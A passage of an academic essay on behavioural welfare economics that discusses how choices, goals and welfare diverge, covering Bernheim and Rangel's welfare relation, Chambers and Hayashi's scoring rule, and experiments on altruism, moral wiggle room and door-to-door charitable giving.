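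The two answers agreed 83 percent of the time on average. An economist who read each choice as the respondent's own forecast of happiness would have been wrong about one time in six. Agreement ranged from well below 50 percent to above 95 percent, depending on the scenario, the respondents and the wording. It was lowest in scenarios that Benjamin and colleagues had built to resemble what the students considered important decisions in their lives, where a mistaken inference would matter most.

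Some disagreement must come from careless answers, and Benjamin and colleagues gave some people the same survey twice to estimate how much. But carelessness would not produce the patterns they found. When one option offered more money, respondents were more likely to say they would choose it than to say it would make them happier. Other factors also helped predict choice after predicted happiness was taken into account, chiefly a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status. Predicted happiness was still by far the best single predictor.

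These results concern imagined choices, and people may choose differently when offered a real job. They also show a gap between choice and welfare only if welfare means happiness or satisfaction with life. Someone who thinks that control over one's life is good in itself could say that a respondent who gave up some happiness for it was still choosing what was best for her. Family happiness is harder to explain in this way because it influenced choices even after allowing for the respondent's own predicted happiness, so concern for family seems to be more than sympathy.

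### Ranking only where choices agree

Both studies compared choices with another measure, such as a dial or a forecast. Many economists distrust such measures and would rather judge welfare from choices alone, but choices often conflict with one another. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed using the choices that do not conflict and drawing no conclusions from the rest.

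They describe a situation by a menu X and an *ancillary condition* d, a feature of the setting that may affect what a person picks but that a planner should ignore when judging the result. The default on a form is an example, as are the order of a list and the time at which the person chooses. Their relation, written P\*, ranks x over y if the person never chooses y when x is available:

x P\* y if and only if, in every situation (X, d) whose menu includes both x and y, y is not in C(X, d).

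Leo has to pick a pension fund, and he can put his money in shares, cash or a mixture. One version of the form arrives with the box for the mixed fund ticked, and the other with the box for shares ticked. If the ticked fund is not on the menu, the form arrives blank. He picks as follows:

| Menu | Mixed fund is the default | Shares are the default |
|---|---|---|
| shares, mixed | mixed | shares |
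| shares, cash | shares | shares |
| mixed, cash | mixed | mixed |
| shares, mixed, cash | mixed | shares |

Leo never takes cash when he could have shares or the mixed fund, so P\* ranks both above cash. A planner can therefore say that moving him from cash to either one is an improvement. Between shares and the mixed fund, he chooses whichever is ticked, so P\* ranks neither above the other.

This lack of a ranking does not mean that Leo is indifferent. If he were, a small improvement, such as a slightly lower fee on the shares fund, would settle the matter. As with Ana's two job offers, it need not.

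On each form, Leo behaves as if he had an ordinary ranking. The ranking is mixed, shares, cash when the mixed fund is the default, and shares, mixed, cash when shares are the default. P\* keeps only what the two rankings have in common, so adding a third form can only shrink it. If the new form has cash as the default and Leo accepts it, he will have chosen each fund at some point when the others were available, and P\* will not rank any fund above another. Fumagalli quotes Bernheim's later admission that the approach "may not be very discerning" where inconsistent choices are pervasive.

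Bernheim and Rangel prove that P\* never has cycles, however erratic the choices are. Suppose it did, with x P\* y, y P\* z and z P\* x. If the person is offered a menu of exactly these three, she cannot choose y because x is available, and for the same kind of reason she cannot choose z or x. But she must choose something, so there can be no such cycle.

Maurice, for example, chose Rome over mountaineering, mountaineering over home, and home over Rome. Suppose he picks Rome when all three are available. Then P\* ranks Rome over mountaineering and mountaineering over home, but it does not rank Rome against home, because he chose home when those were the only two options and Rome when he could have any of the three. P\* is not transitive here, but a planner can still use it to say that Maurice would be better off in Rome than on a mountain.

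P\* also never overrules a choice. If someone picks y from a menu in some situation, P\* ranks nothing on that menu above y. Any other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs. If a relation ranks x above y and P\* does not, the person chose y from some menu that included x, and the relation treats that choice as a mistake. An economist who wants to rank more pairs than P\* does must therefore be prepared to say that some of the person's choices were wrong.

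Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to leave a situation out of the record if, for example, the person was confused by the form. In later work, Bernheim counted a choice as a mistake if it rests on a description of the options that conflicts with the information available to the person, and if she would have chosen differently without that misunderstanding. The cold-water study shows why the analyst might need such a rule. If a student picks the long trial whenever he can choose between the two, P\* ranks the long trial higher. To remove that ranking, the analyst has to discard his choices because he misjudged the pain, and the evidence that he misjudged it comes from the dial.

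Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant independently developed a similar approach, calling the ancillary conditions *frames*. As Bernheim and Rangel describe it, their relation ranks x over y if the person picks x from the pair {x, y} in every frame. Choices from larger menus do not count. For Leo, the result is the same as with P\*. For Maurice, it is worse than with P\*, since his choices from pairs form a cycle. The dinner guest takes nothing from a basket with one apple, but takes an apple when there are two. Rubinstein and Salant's relation therefore ranks taking nothing above taking an apple, while P\* leaves the two unranked.

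In a later paper, Rubinstein and Salant instead made assumptions about the psychological process that turns a person's preferences into choices. An analyst using this approach might assume that a tick only distracts Leo and that he thinks for himself when the form is blank. If he picks the mixed fund over shares on a blank form, the analyst can rank the mixed fund higher, although P\* would still not rank the two. That ranking is reliable only if the assumption about ticks is correct.

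### From frequencies to a ranking

Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Choice and individual welfare*, thought that P\* left too many options unranked to be of much use, so they looked for a rule that always gives a complete ranking. In their opening example, you are choosing a gift for a friend who chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}, the same pattern as the dinner guest's. Should you give her y, which she chose from the larger menu, or x, which she chose when only x and y were available? They say that any answer requires a value judgement from outside her choices, and they study what form that judgement can take.

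Their data are the proportions in which a person chooses each option in each situation. Their main condition, *Combination*, concerns pooled records. If a person's choices on weekdays support ranking x at least as high as y, and her choices at weekends do too, then so must the two records taken together. With some further conditions, including one that lets the ranking of two options depend only on how often she chooses those two, Combination leaves just one kind of rule. Each option gets a score:

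score of x = the sum, over all situations that offer x, of (weight of x in that situation) × (proportion of times she chose x there).

If every situation in Leo's table has a weight of 1, shares and the mixed fund each score 4, because he chose each of them in four of the eight situations, and cash scores 0. The rule therefore ranks shares and the mixed fund equally, whereas P\* does not rank them against each other. If choices on the form with the mixed fund ticked count double, the mixed fund wins by 7 to 5, but shares win by the same margin if choices on the other form count double instead.

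The analyst therefore has to decide in advance which situations matter more. Chambers and Hayashi call this a "prior view". They suggest, for example, that a choice of something near the end of a list might deserve extra weight, because people tend to overlook what comes last. They also show that when choices fit a single strict ranking, weights that depend only on the size of the menu make no difference, because the scores reproduce that ranking. They describe the resulting ranking as a suitable stand-in for welfare, not as the person's true preference.

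They acknowledge that, whatever the weights, the rule will rank an addictive drug as good for people who start taking it and never stop, because their choices consistently favour it.

### What the repairs do for Ana

Ana's choices on her day off were already consistent, so P\* reproduces C, which ranks the promised shift first, the visit second and rest last. This is the reverse of W. Chambers and Hayashi's scores give the same order as P\* for any weights that depend only on menu size. Both methods therefore repeat the mistake of counting the cancelled shift as a loss.

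An analyst could try leaving out the situations in which the promise binds her. That leaves only the menu with rest and the visit, from which she picks the visit. P\* would then rank the visit over rest, which matches her goals but still misranks her welfare, since rest is better for her.

The garden party gives a similar result. Bernheim and Rangel test whether a feature belongs to the option or to the setting by asking whether it would change if a planner took over the choice. A car's colour would not change, so it belongs to the option, but the identity of the chooser would, so it belongs to the setting. When the guest picks a chair for himself, he always leaves the most comfortable one, so P\* ranks an ordinary chair above it. A host who followed P\* would give him an ordinary chair, though he would have been delighted with the most comfortable one.

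Bernheim and Rangel could reply that they never claimed to measure welfare in this sense. Bernheim says that their framework defines welfare directly in terms of choice, not well-being or the person's underlying objectives. On that definition, Ana is worse off when the hospital cancels the shift, because she has lost what she would have chosen. The definition is consistent, but the hospital can't use it to find out whether the cancellation did Ana any good.

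Perhaps planners should defer to people's preferences anyway, out of respect for their autonomy. Adler and Decancq argue this way using the example of Philippe, who prefers one combination of income, health and other features of his life to another. If a planner gives the second combination a higher welfare score, she substitutes her own judgement of what makes his life go well for his. They would first "launder" his preferences by correcting them for inconsistency and bad information.

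This is a good argument about Philippe, who has made a judgement about his own life. But Ana made no such judgement when she went to work, and she would probably agree that a day in bed would have done her more good. The hospital can respect her autonomy by letting her keep her promise, and can also record that she would have been better off at home without overruling any opinion of hers.

### The rational agent inside

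Leo may have had no opinion about shares until he opened the envelope. But an economist who launders his preferences, or tries to strip out the effect of the tick, seems to assume that he has a settled view about pension funds that the form has obscured. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that much of behavioural welfare economics treats people this way, as if each had an inner rational agent with well-informed and consistent preferences. Fumagalli quotes their view that there is "no general reason" to think that such agents "exist at all".

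Fumagalli presents the objection as a dilemma. If the corrected preferences are meant to be real attitudes in Leo's mind, psychology gives little reason to believe they exist. If they are only the preferences he would have in ideal conditions, it is unclear why satisfying them would benefit the actual Leo. The economist Tyler Cowen made the second point, writing that a self with radically different mental capacities would be a different individual, and so could not judge the original person's welfare.

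In reply, Fumagalli separates three theories on which a person is well off to the extent that her preferences are satisfied. They differ in which preferences count:

- *Actual* preferences are the ones she happens to have when she chooses.
- *Informed* preferences are the ones she can form from accurate information and careful judgement.
- *Ideal* preferences are the ones she would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning.

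He gives up the first and third and defends the second. An informed preference must meet conditions on information and consistency, but these conditions are matters of degree and can vary with what is at stake.

Fumagalli then denies that informed preferences need an inner agent. The conditions apply to the preferences, not to the process that produced them. An analyst can check whether Leo understood the charges and whether his choices are transitive without assuming that a second, wiser Leo exists. His example is Bernheim and Rangel's method, which does not assume that a person's choices reflect a complete ranking. Bernheim says that people often weigh the different aspects of an option only when they have to choose.

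The objection does not apply to P\*, because P\* does not rank shares against the mixed fund. It still applies to an analyst who claims that Leo really prefers the mixed fund. Sugden called the belief that economists can reconstruct such preferences a mirage, but Fumagalli thinks he exaggerates. Analysts can build on the transitive part of a person's choices, use eye-tracking to see which options the person looked at, and ask factual questions to check whether the person understood them. Where ambiguity remains, they can give a range. If Leo would pay £20 for financial advice on one form and £35 on another, an analyst can treat these as limits on what the advice is worth to him.

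Fumagalli also replies that informed preferences are closely enough connected to the person's actual welfare. He argues that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying confused ones. People with intransitive preferences can lose money for nothing, as the stamp collector did, and many who discover that their choices are intransitive are willing to revise them.

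If satisfying informed preferences tends to bring higher payoffs, that is a reason to treat those preferences as *evidence* of welfare, as Hausman would. Fumagalli defends the stronger claim that welfare consists in satisfying them. But to say that satisfying them tends to bring higher payoffs, we need some other measure of payoffs, and that measure then seems to be what determines welfare. Fumagalli partly answers this by allowing welfare to have several constituents and holding that his theory need not list them all, but this makes it harder to see what the theory adds to the list.

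Even if the theory survives this objection, it does not help with Ana's case. Her preference for keeping her promise is consistent and rests on accurate information, and more reflection would probably strengthen it. Fumagalli acknowledges that philosophers disagree about informed preferences for things that seem unrelated to a person's welfare. He replies that many cases are undisputed, and that the disputed ones are difficult for reasons that have little to do with his theory. But preferences about other people are a large exception for a theory of what welfare is.

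Fanciullo would deal with the exception by distinguishing two senses of "preference". A person's *behavioural* preference reflects everything that motivates her, while her *genuine* preference reflects only what she finds attractive or repellent in itself. In an example he takes from Hausman, Jill is attracted to the wine at dinner but drinks water because she has promised her husband to stay sober. She has a behavioural preference for water and a genuine preference for wine. Fanciullo links choice to the behavioural sense and welfare to the genuine one.

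The distinction describes Jill well, and it explains why Ana's choice to work is such weak evidence of her welfare. But people can be genuinely attracted to things that don't benefit them. Tom is enthusiastic about the survival of a bog he will never see. If Ana looks forward to keeping her uncle company, she genuinely prefers the visit, even though rest would do her more good. A theorist could count only genuine preferences about the person's own life, but someone would then have to decide whether an afternoon with a sick uncle belongs to Ana's life or to his.

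## How the match between the three changes with the setting

When Ana buys her own groceries, the choice clearly concerns her own life, and what she picks is fair evidence of what is good for her. That inference may fail when she votes or works under a nursing code, even though her character has not changed. Whether W, G and C agree therefore depends on both the agent and the *setting*. The setting is the circumstances of a choice apart from the options, such as the agent's role and who is watching.

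### Five settings

The table applies the three assumptions about self-interest to a typical adult in five settings. The entries are judgements about ordinary cases, not findings.

| Setting | Self-centred welfare | Self-welfare goal | Self-goal choice | What a choice suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying one's own groceries | plausible | plausible | plausible | the food was good for her, if she knew what she was buying |
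| Voting | doubtful, since results can delight or depress her | doubtful, since one vote hardly affects her welfare | plausible for which candidate, less so for turning out | which candidate she wants to win, unless she votes tactically |
| Acting as a trustee | plausible | doubtful | doubtful | what she thinks is good for the beneficiary |
| Giving when asked in person | doubtful | plausible for some givers | plausible | she cares about the cause or found it hard to refuse |
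| Working under a professional code | plausible | doubtful | doubtful where the code gives an order | what the code requires |

The entries beside a setting may not hold in every case. If Ana is buying food for a child's party, she is in the same shop, but we can learn little about her own tastes from what she buys.

An observer learns most about a professional's goals from the choices that the professional code leaves open. If the code requires nurses to report their own mistakes, Ana's report of a wrong dose shows only that she follows the code. If she then stays an hour after her shift to explain the mistake to the patient's family, which no rule requires, that is some evidence of what she is trying to achieve.

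Experimenters can check judgements like these by keeping the material options nearly fixed and changing the setting.

### Helping when it is easy to look away

Someone who helps a person in pain may want the pain to stop or may want to stop seeing it. In 1981, the psychologist Daniel Batson and four colleagues tried to separate these motives. They had 44 women students watch on closed-circuit television as another student, Elaine, appeared to receive electric shocks. Elaine was an actor and the shocks were not real. After two of the planned ten trials, the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

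For half the students, escape was difficult, because anyone who declined would have to go on watching. The others had been told that they needed to watch only the first two trials. The experimenters also varied how much the students were likely to feel for Elaine, by giving them a questionnaire that made her values and interests look either like their own or very different. These are the numbers who offered to take the shocks:

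| | Escape easy | Escape difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Elaine like the student | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

When Elaine seemed unlike them, most students helped if they would otherwise have had to watch, but few did if they could leave. Being able to leave changed W for these students by making it less unpleasant to decline. Their choices changed with it, which suggests that they were mainly looking after themselves. When Elaine seemed like them, being able to leave made almost no difference to whether they helped, as we would expect if their goal was to spare her.

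If escape had been difficult for every student, 7 of 11 in one group and 9 of 11 in the other would have helped, and an observer could hardly have told the groups apart. As with Ana and Bea, the difference in their choices becomes clear only when there is an easy exit.

Batson and his colleagues later ran similar studies in which students heard a taped interview with a student who was suffering. According to Oster's summary in *Effects of Personal Norms and Responsibility Denial on Volunteering to Help*, when escape was hard, people helped at a high rate whether they felt empathy or only distress. When escape was easy, only those who felt empathy helped at a high rate.

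With 11 students in each group, the 1981 percentages are rough. The design also rules out only one self-interested motive, the wish to stop watching Elaine. A student who expected to feel guilty all evening if she left might take the shocks to spare herself the guilt, even when she was free to go.

### Sharing when the effect can stay unknown

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, gave people a way to avoid that sort of guilt. They used a *dictator game*, in which one player, the dictator, decides how much money both players get. In the baseline version, the dictator could choose:

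- A: $6 for herself and $1 for the other player
- B: $5 for each of them

Here 74 percent chose B. In the hidden version, the dictator still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but a coin toss had determined whether the other player's payments were the same as above or swapped, with $5 from A and $1 from B. The dictator could click a button to find out for free, but about half did not. Among dictators who were in fact playing with the baseline payments, only 37 percent chose B.

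A dictator who stays ignorant can choose A without being selfish, because either option gives the other player $3 on average and A gives her a dollar more. Her decision not to click is what needs explaining. Compared with choosing A blindly, clicking and then picking whichever option gives the other player $5 leaves her 50 cents worse off on average and the other player $2 better off. That is the same ratio as in the baseline game, where a dictator who chooses B gives up $1 so that the other player gains $4. Someone who chooses B in the baseline game because she considers that a good trade should therefore click.

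C therefore changed with the setting, but the choices alone do not show why. Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people shared in the baseline game mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. If so, G gives the other player's money little weight, and the baseline version makes choosing A unpleasant. People may instead follow a norm against *knowingly* costing someone $4 to gain $1. That norm can keep them from pursuing their own goals in the baseline game, but it does not apply to a dictator who has not clicked.

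Clicking takes a little effort and delays payment, and people tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these differences. Their dictators had to open one of two folders, one marked to reveal the other player's payments and the other marked not to, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. B's share was 78 percent in the baseline game and 22 percent in the hidden one. But only 27 of the 54 students were dictators, so a few people could change these figures a lot.

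In *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment at the University of Pittsburgh. They analysed decisions by 213 participants, compared with 35 in the original, and found an effect of similar size.

Not every attempt to replicate the effect has succeeded. Lind and colleagues used a design close to the original and found that 78 percent of dictators chose to learn the other player's payments. The share who acted selfishly did not differ significantly from the baseline. The effect occurs in some laboratories, but how many people stay ignorant seems to depend on details of the experiment unrelated to the payments.

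### Giving when someone rings the doorbell

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier studied the question in a field experiment, reported in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012). Between April and October 2008, their solicitors visited 7,668 households in towns around Chicago to raise money for either a well-liked local children's hospital or a little-known hazard research centre in another state. One group of households had no warning. A second found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, usually giving the hour of the visit. A third got the flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

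We would expect people who like giving to a charity to try to be in when the solicitor calls, or to send a cheque if they cannot be, whereas people who give because it is hard to refuse would stay away from the door and send nothing.

Without a flyer, about 41 percent of households opened the door. The plain flyer lowered that rate by 9 percent and the flyer with the box lowered it by 23 percent. The plain flyer had no clear effect on how many people gave. The flyer with the box lowered the share who gave by 28 percent for the hospital, from a base of about 7 percent, and by 40 percent for the research centre, from a base of about 5 percent. Almost all the fall was in gifts of $10 or less. Only one of 7,668 households gave by post or online.

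The result for the hospital is weaker than these percentages suggest. In the raw data, a larger share of households gave to it with the box (7.9 percent) than without a flyer (6.8 percent). The fall appears only after adjusting for the solicitor, the day and the neighbourhood. That adjustment is reasonable because the researchers did not run every version in every period. Even with it, the estimate for the hospital alone is not statistically significant, although the estimate for the two charities together is.

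To estimate what the visits did to people's welfare, DellaVigna and colleagues fitted a model of the household's decision. For a gift of g dollars, up to $10, the effect of the visit on the giver is

U = V(g) − g − S × (10 − g),

where V(g) is what it is worth to her that she has given the charity g dollars, and S is the social pressure she feels for each dollar by which her gift falls short of $10. Larger gifts escape the pressure. For the hospital, they estimated that giving nothing to the solicitor's face costs $3.75, so S is about 0.375. For the research centre, giving nothing costs $1.44.

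Suppose Rosa would value the first dollar she gave the hospital at 75 cents, and each further dollar a little less. Left alone, she gives nothing. At the door, her first dollar also spares her 37.5 cents' worth of embarrassment, so it is now worth giving. With the curve that DellaVigna and colleagues estimated, she stops at about $2.20. For her, the possible outcomes are worth:

- no visit: $0
- a visit at which she gives $2.20: −$3.62
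- a visit at which she refuses: −$3.75

Once Rosa has opened the door, giving is the best thing she can do for herself. An observer can correctly infer that giving was better for her than refusing, but not that the visit did her good, because it left her $3.62 worse off. What she wants for the hospital is the same before and after the bell rings. The solicitor's presence changes W by making it unpleasant to keep her money, and this in turn changes C.

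According to the model, the visit left about half of the donors worse off, although roughly three quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure. A visit without warning lowered welfare by an average of $1.10 per household contacted when the hospital was collecting and 44 cents when the research centre was, counting households where nobody answered. The 44-cent estimate has a standard error of 30 cents, so the true loss could easily be zero. The loss is larger for the hospital because people find it harder to refuse a charity they like. The flyer with the box roughly halved both losses.

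These estimates cover the welfare of the people solicited, not of the children in the hospital. The cold-water study measured welfare with a dial, but DellaVigna and colleagues inferred it from whether people opened the door, how much they gave, and how a separate set of households responded to payments for answering a survey. Their method assumes that avoiding a fundraiser reveals welfare, rather than that giving does. This is an improvement because people can decide whether to be at home without a fundraiser in front of them. But someone may dread a visit and be glad of it afterwards, and DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge that in such a case their figures reflect what the person expected when reading the flyer, not what they felt at the door.

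### One ordering over richer outcomes

The same model can support a different reading of all three experiments. It gives each household one utility function, which stays the same with or without a flyer. Rosa never acts against hers. She ranks having no visit above giving $2.20, and giving $2.20 above refusing in person, and the flyer only changes which of these she can get. An economist could say that her choices, goals and welfare agree throughout, and that the observer went wrong by looking only at the money.

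This reading also fits the other experiments once reputation and self-image are taken into account. The student who could not leave would have had to watch Elaine suffer, which is worse for the student than leaving. The dictator who does not click gets $6 and can still think of herself as fair, while one who knowingly takes $6 and leaves $1 cannot. Good evidence supports redescribing the options in this way, which is like distinguishing the last apple from an apple with others left in the basket.

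Some of the best evidence comes from *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006). People who had $10 to divide in a dictator game could instead take $9 and leave, in which case the other player got nothing and never learned that there had been a game. About one third left. No sensible ranking of the money alone explains this choice. A player who stayed could have kept all $10, which is better for her, or kept $9 and given away $1, which is as good for her and better for the other player. Those who left seem to have paid a dollar so that nobody would be disappointed in them. When the other player would never find out about the game anyway, almost nobody paid to leave.

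Reputation cannot be the whole explanation. In Larson and Capra's baseline game, most dictators shared even though the experimenters did not know who had chosen what and the other player did not know who the dictator was. A defender of the single ordering then has to appeal to self-image, which is harder to observe. In the door-to-door study, also, 12 percent of households that could tick the opt-out box did so, although this let the solicitor, and perhaps the neighbours, see that they did not want to be asked. DellaVigna and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that people give mainly to signal generosity, but it fits well with a dislike of refusing in person.

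A single preference ordering is less useful than it appears for inferring welfare from choices. Even if Rosa has one, a charity that sees only her $2.20 donation cannot distinguish her from a neighbour who was hoping the solicitor would call. The charity also needs to know how the visit changed her other options, which is information about the setting.

### Predictions that could separate the readings

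If self-image can have any value in any setting, the single ordering can fit every result, so it predicts nothing. To test it, we have to estimate how much a person values self-image in one setting and use that estimate to predict their choices in another.

Ahumada and colleagues came close to doing this. Besides the hidden-information game, they replicated two experiments on other excuses for selfishness. In one, first run by Christine Exley, people used the risk that a donation might not reach a charity as a reason not to give. They valued a risky donation 9.8 percentage points lower when the alternative was sure money for themselves than when it was sure money for the charity. In the replication, the gap was 4.7 points. A related finding, that people become keener on gambles for themselves when the alternative is a sure donation, did not replicate. In the other experiment, people who stood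 to gain more from acting selfishly formed a worse opinion of their partner, which made selfishness easier to justify. The replication found weaker support for this result than the original study did.

Each participant played the hidden-information game and one of the other two, so Ahumada and colleagues could check whether the same people made excuses in both. If one stable concern for self-image produced all this behaviour, people with a strong concern should have made excuses in both games. The researchers found no substantial correlations, and the weak ones they found tended to be negative. They caution that people may have a limited number of excuses they can use in front of one experimenter in an hour, so using one would discourage using another. The result counts against the simplest self-image explanation but leaves room for more complicated ones.

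Another approach is to remove self-image. The registered study *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image* puts AI decision-makers in the hidden-information game and has people judge their decisions. However, a system trained on human writing might copy the human pattern even if it has no self-image to protect, which weakens the comparison.

A sharper test would compare what a person pays to avoid a request with what she gives when nobody asks. Suppose Nora gives $5 whenever a collector calls. Let e be the most she would pay to prevent the visit, v what it is worth to her that the charity gets $5 from her, and r any discomfort that remains after she has given. If one ordering over money, charity and image guides her throughout, the visit costs her 5 − v + r, and she should be willing to pay exactly that to prevent it:

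e = 5 − v + r, so v is at least 5 − e.

This gives two predictions. If Nora doesn't care about the charity and gives only to avoid embarrassment, v is zero and she should pay at least $5 to be left alone. If she would pay only $1, then the charity getting $5 must be worth at least $4 to her. She should then accept a private offer, with no collector present, to pay $3 to have $5 sent to the charity.

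Now suppose she will not pay a cent to avoid the collector and also turns down the private offer. The ordering we fitted to her is then wrong, because it implies that the charity's $5 is worth at least $5 to her. Her behaviour makes sense if she follows a rule of giving to people who come to the door and thinks that paying to avoid them would break it. She may then be acting from commitment in Sen's sense.

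A defender could add another term and say that dodging the collector would also damage Nora's opinion of herself. But if she wants to keep a good opinion of herself, she should take easier ways of doing so when they arise, as many of the dictators did by leaving the button alone. We could test this, for example, by offering her a free cinema ticket for the hour when she happens to know the collector will call, so that she can miss him without seeming to dodge him. If she takes the ticket but usually turns down such offers when no collector is due, self-image is the better explanation. If she stays in to answer the door, the rule is the better explanation.

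## The case for keeping one ordering

If Nora turns down the cinema ticket so that she can answer the door, an economist can still say that she prefers staying in to seeing the film because of her rule about collectors. On this view, rules and promises help determine a person's preferences instead of competing with them. Defenders of a single ordering develop this idea in different ways. Hausman wants "preference" to mean one ranking that takes in everything the agent thinks relevant, and he leaves evidence to settle how that ranking relates to welfare. Some economists want the word to mean only a pattern in choices. Gary Becker extended the utility function to cover altruism and habit.

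### Everything the agent thinks relevant

In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman defines preferences as "total subjective comparative evaluations". They are comparative because they rank one thing against another, and subjective because they are states of mind that observers must infer. They are total because they reflect every consideration the person thinks relevant, even if she is hasty or ill-informed.

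Suppose Bonnie would like to go out with her friends but stays at home because she has promised to babysit. Most people would say that she preferred to go out but kept her promise. Hausman thinks economists should say that she preferred to stay at home because she had promised. Their theory makes choice depend only on constraints, beliefs and preferences. If a promise could change Bonnie's choice without affecting her preferences, an economist who knew all three would still fail to predict that she would stay in.

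Hausman agrees with Sen that preference differs from choice and that people often want things that do them no good. In his 2005 article "Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference", he objected to Sen's proposal that economists recognise several notions of preference. He thought they would do better to keep one and study the many factors that determine it.

He also thinks Sen misdescribed ordinary usage. Sen wrote in the 1970s that a person who prefers x to y, in the usual sense, must regard himself as better off with x. But parents buying shoes for a seven-year-old think about which pair is best for the child. A driver who shoots another in a fit of road rage wants to hurt someone and may not be thinking about his own welfare.

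Hausman therefore accepts that W can differ from the ranking that guides choice, but his account does not allow for a conflict between preference and commitment. In his usage, Ana prefers the shift she promised to cover. Her rankings of the options by what they would do for her uncle and by what would be good for her are both *partial* rankings. Describing her this way loses no information, but we can no longer say that she acted against her preferences, since only a random error could make her do that, given her beliefs.

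In return, economists get a simple model that applies whatever a person's motives are. Hausman grants that it is a poor model for anyone who wants to understand how people deliberate.

### Preferences as evidence of welfare

If people can have preferences about anything, satisfying a preference cannot be what makes a person's life go well. Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson accepted this in "Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics" (2009), but argued that economists can still use preferences as evidence of welfare. When people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences are a reliable sign of what is good for them. Economists can use this evidence without a theory of what welfare is.

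By this standard, Ana's preference for one brand of bread over another is good evidence of her welfare, but her preference for the promised shift is not, because it comes from the promise. An analyst who follows Hausman and McPherson will therefore not report that the cancelled shift made her worse off, and he needs other evidence, such as her own account, before he can report that it made her better off. To know whether to discount her preference, he has to find out why she ranked the shift first, which means looking at her partial rankings as well as the total one.

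### Darcy and Elizabeth

Hausman's single ranking also differs from the choice relation C. His main example is the scene in *Pride and Prejudice* where Darcy proposes to Elizabeth despite her lack of a dowry and her mother's vulgarity, and she refuses because she thinks he is arrogant.

Hausman treats the scene as a game. Darcy moves first and can propose or keep quiet. If he keeps quiet, the game ends. If he proposes, Elizabeth accepts or refuses. With 3 for a player's best outcome and 1 for the worst, their rankings are:

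| Outcome | Darcy | Elizabeth |
|---|---|---|
| He proposes and she accepts | 3 | 1 |
| He does not propose | 2 | 2 |
| He proposes and she refuses | 1 | 3 |

Elizabeth's refusal reveals that she prefers refusing to accepting. But Darcy never chooses between being accepted and being refused, because the answer is up to her. A game theorist still needs to know how he ranks those outcomes. He proposes because he likes acceptance best and expects her to say yes. If he had known her ranking, he would not have proposed, and would have got his second-best outcome instead of his worst.

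As with Romeo, an observer who inferred Darcy's preferences directly from his actions would wrongly conclude that he preferred being refused to keeping quiet.

Defenders of revealed preference, including the game theorist Ken Binmore, reply that preference depends on what a person would choose if she had the choice. Darcy would presumably choose acceptance if someone let him decide Elizabeth's answer. Hausman objects that hypothetical choices are predictions, which are no easier to observe than preferences. He imagines giving King Charles a blue button that keeps the United States in NATO and a red one that takes it out. We cannot predict which button he would press without knowing what he believes the buttons do.

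Letting Darcy choose Elizabeth's answer would also change the outcome. He presumably wants her to accept him freely, which she could not do if he dictated her answer. Like the guest at the garden party, he may want something only if someone else chooses it.

A revealed preference theorist could do better by looking at what Darcy might do to improve his chances. If he would pay a friend to speak well of him to Elizabeth, that suggests he wants her to accept. This reply deals with the problem that Darcy cannot choose Elizabeth's answer, because paying the friend is a choice he could make. But it still depends on information about his beliefs, since his willingness to pay supports that conclusion only if he believes the friend's praise will help.

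### Utility as a summary of choice

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend a much narrower use of utility in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They think economic models should include things that affect what people choose, such as prices and incomes, but not facts about how people choose, such as what happens in their brains. Utility is then a compact description of choices. Like Bernheim, they also define welfare by choice.

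Sen's criticism that economists confuse utility with well-being does not apply to economists who keep to these definitions. They can agree with everything Sen said about sympathy and commitment while maintaining that it belongs to another subject.

Binmore warns against treating utility as a cause of choice, because economists assign an option more utility on the grounds that a person chooses it. He applies this to the prisoner's dilemma. If Mira's points in the flat swap summarise what she would choose, then by definition she will not clean. If she does clean, the theorist has written down the wrong numbers. This protects the theory from apparent counterexamples, but it leaves no way to describe Mira as someone who cleans Jon's flat while hoping to hear that only Jon has cleaned.

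A single preference ordering is useful for prediction. In the usual method, as Bernheim and Rangel describe it, economists fit a utility function to choices from some menus and use it to predict choices from others. They can do this for a household or a firm without asking whether it has a mind.

But even these predictions depend on beliefs. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that theorists need some information about mental states, but only to describe the options. On Thoma's proposal, Sam chose what she took to be avocado, and her preferences can still be patterns in her choices as long as we describe the options as she saw them.

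Suppose the hospital cancels Ana's shift but the message never reaches her, and she goes to the ward. We can say she chose from the menu she thought she had, which still included the shift, so her choice fits C. But a colleague who read the message and came in anyway, hoping to be useful, would have made a different choice, even though their behaviour would look the same. Hausman raises this sort of case against Thoma because, if menus depend on beliefs, behaviour alone doesn't show what someone chose. Thoma can accept this result, but it is incompatible with Samuelson's project of doing without mental states.

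According to Beck, Thoma sees three advantages in leaving the mind out of the definition of preference: economics keeps a clear boundary with psychology, its results do not depend on disputed theories of how people decide, and it can cover agents who decide in different ways. Beck replies that *functionalism* offers the same advantages. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. An economist who takes this view can say that preferences cause choices and leave others to discover the mechanism.

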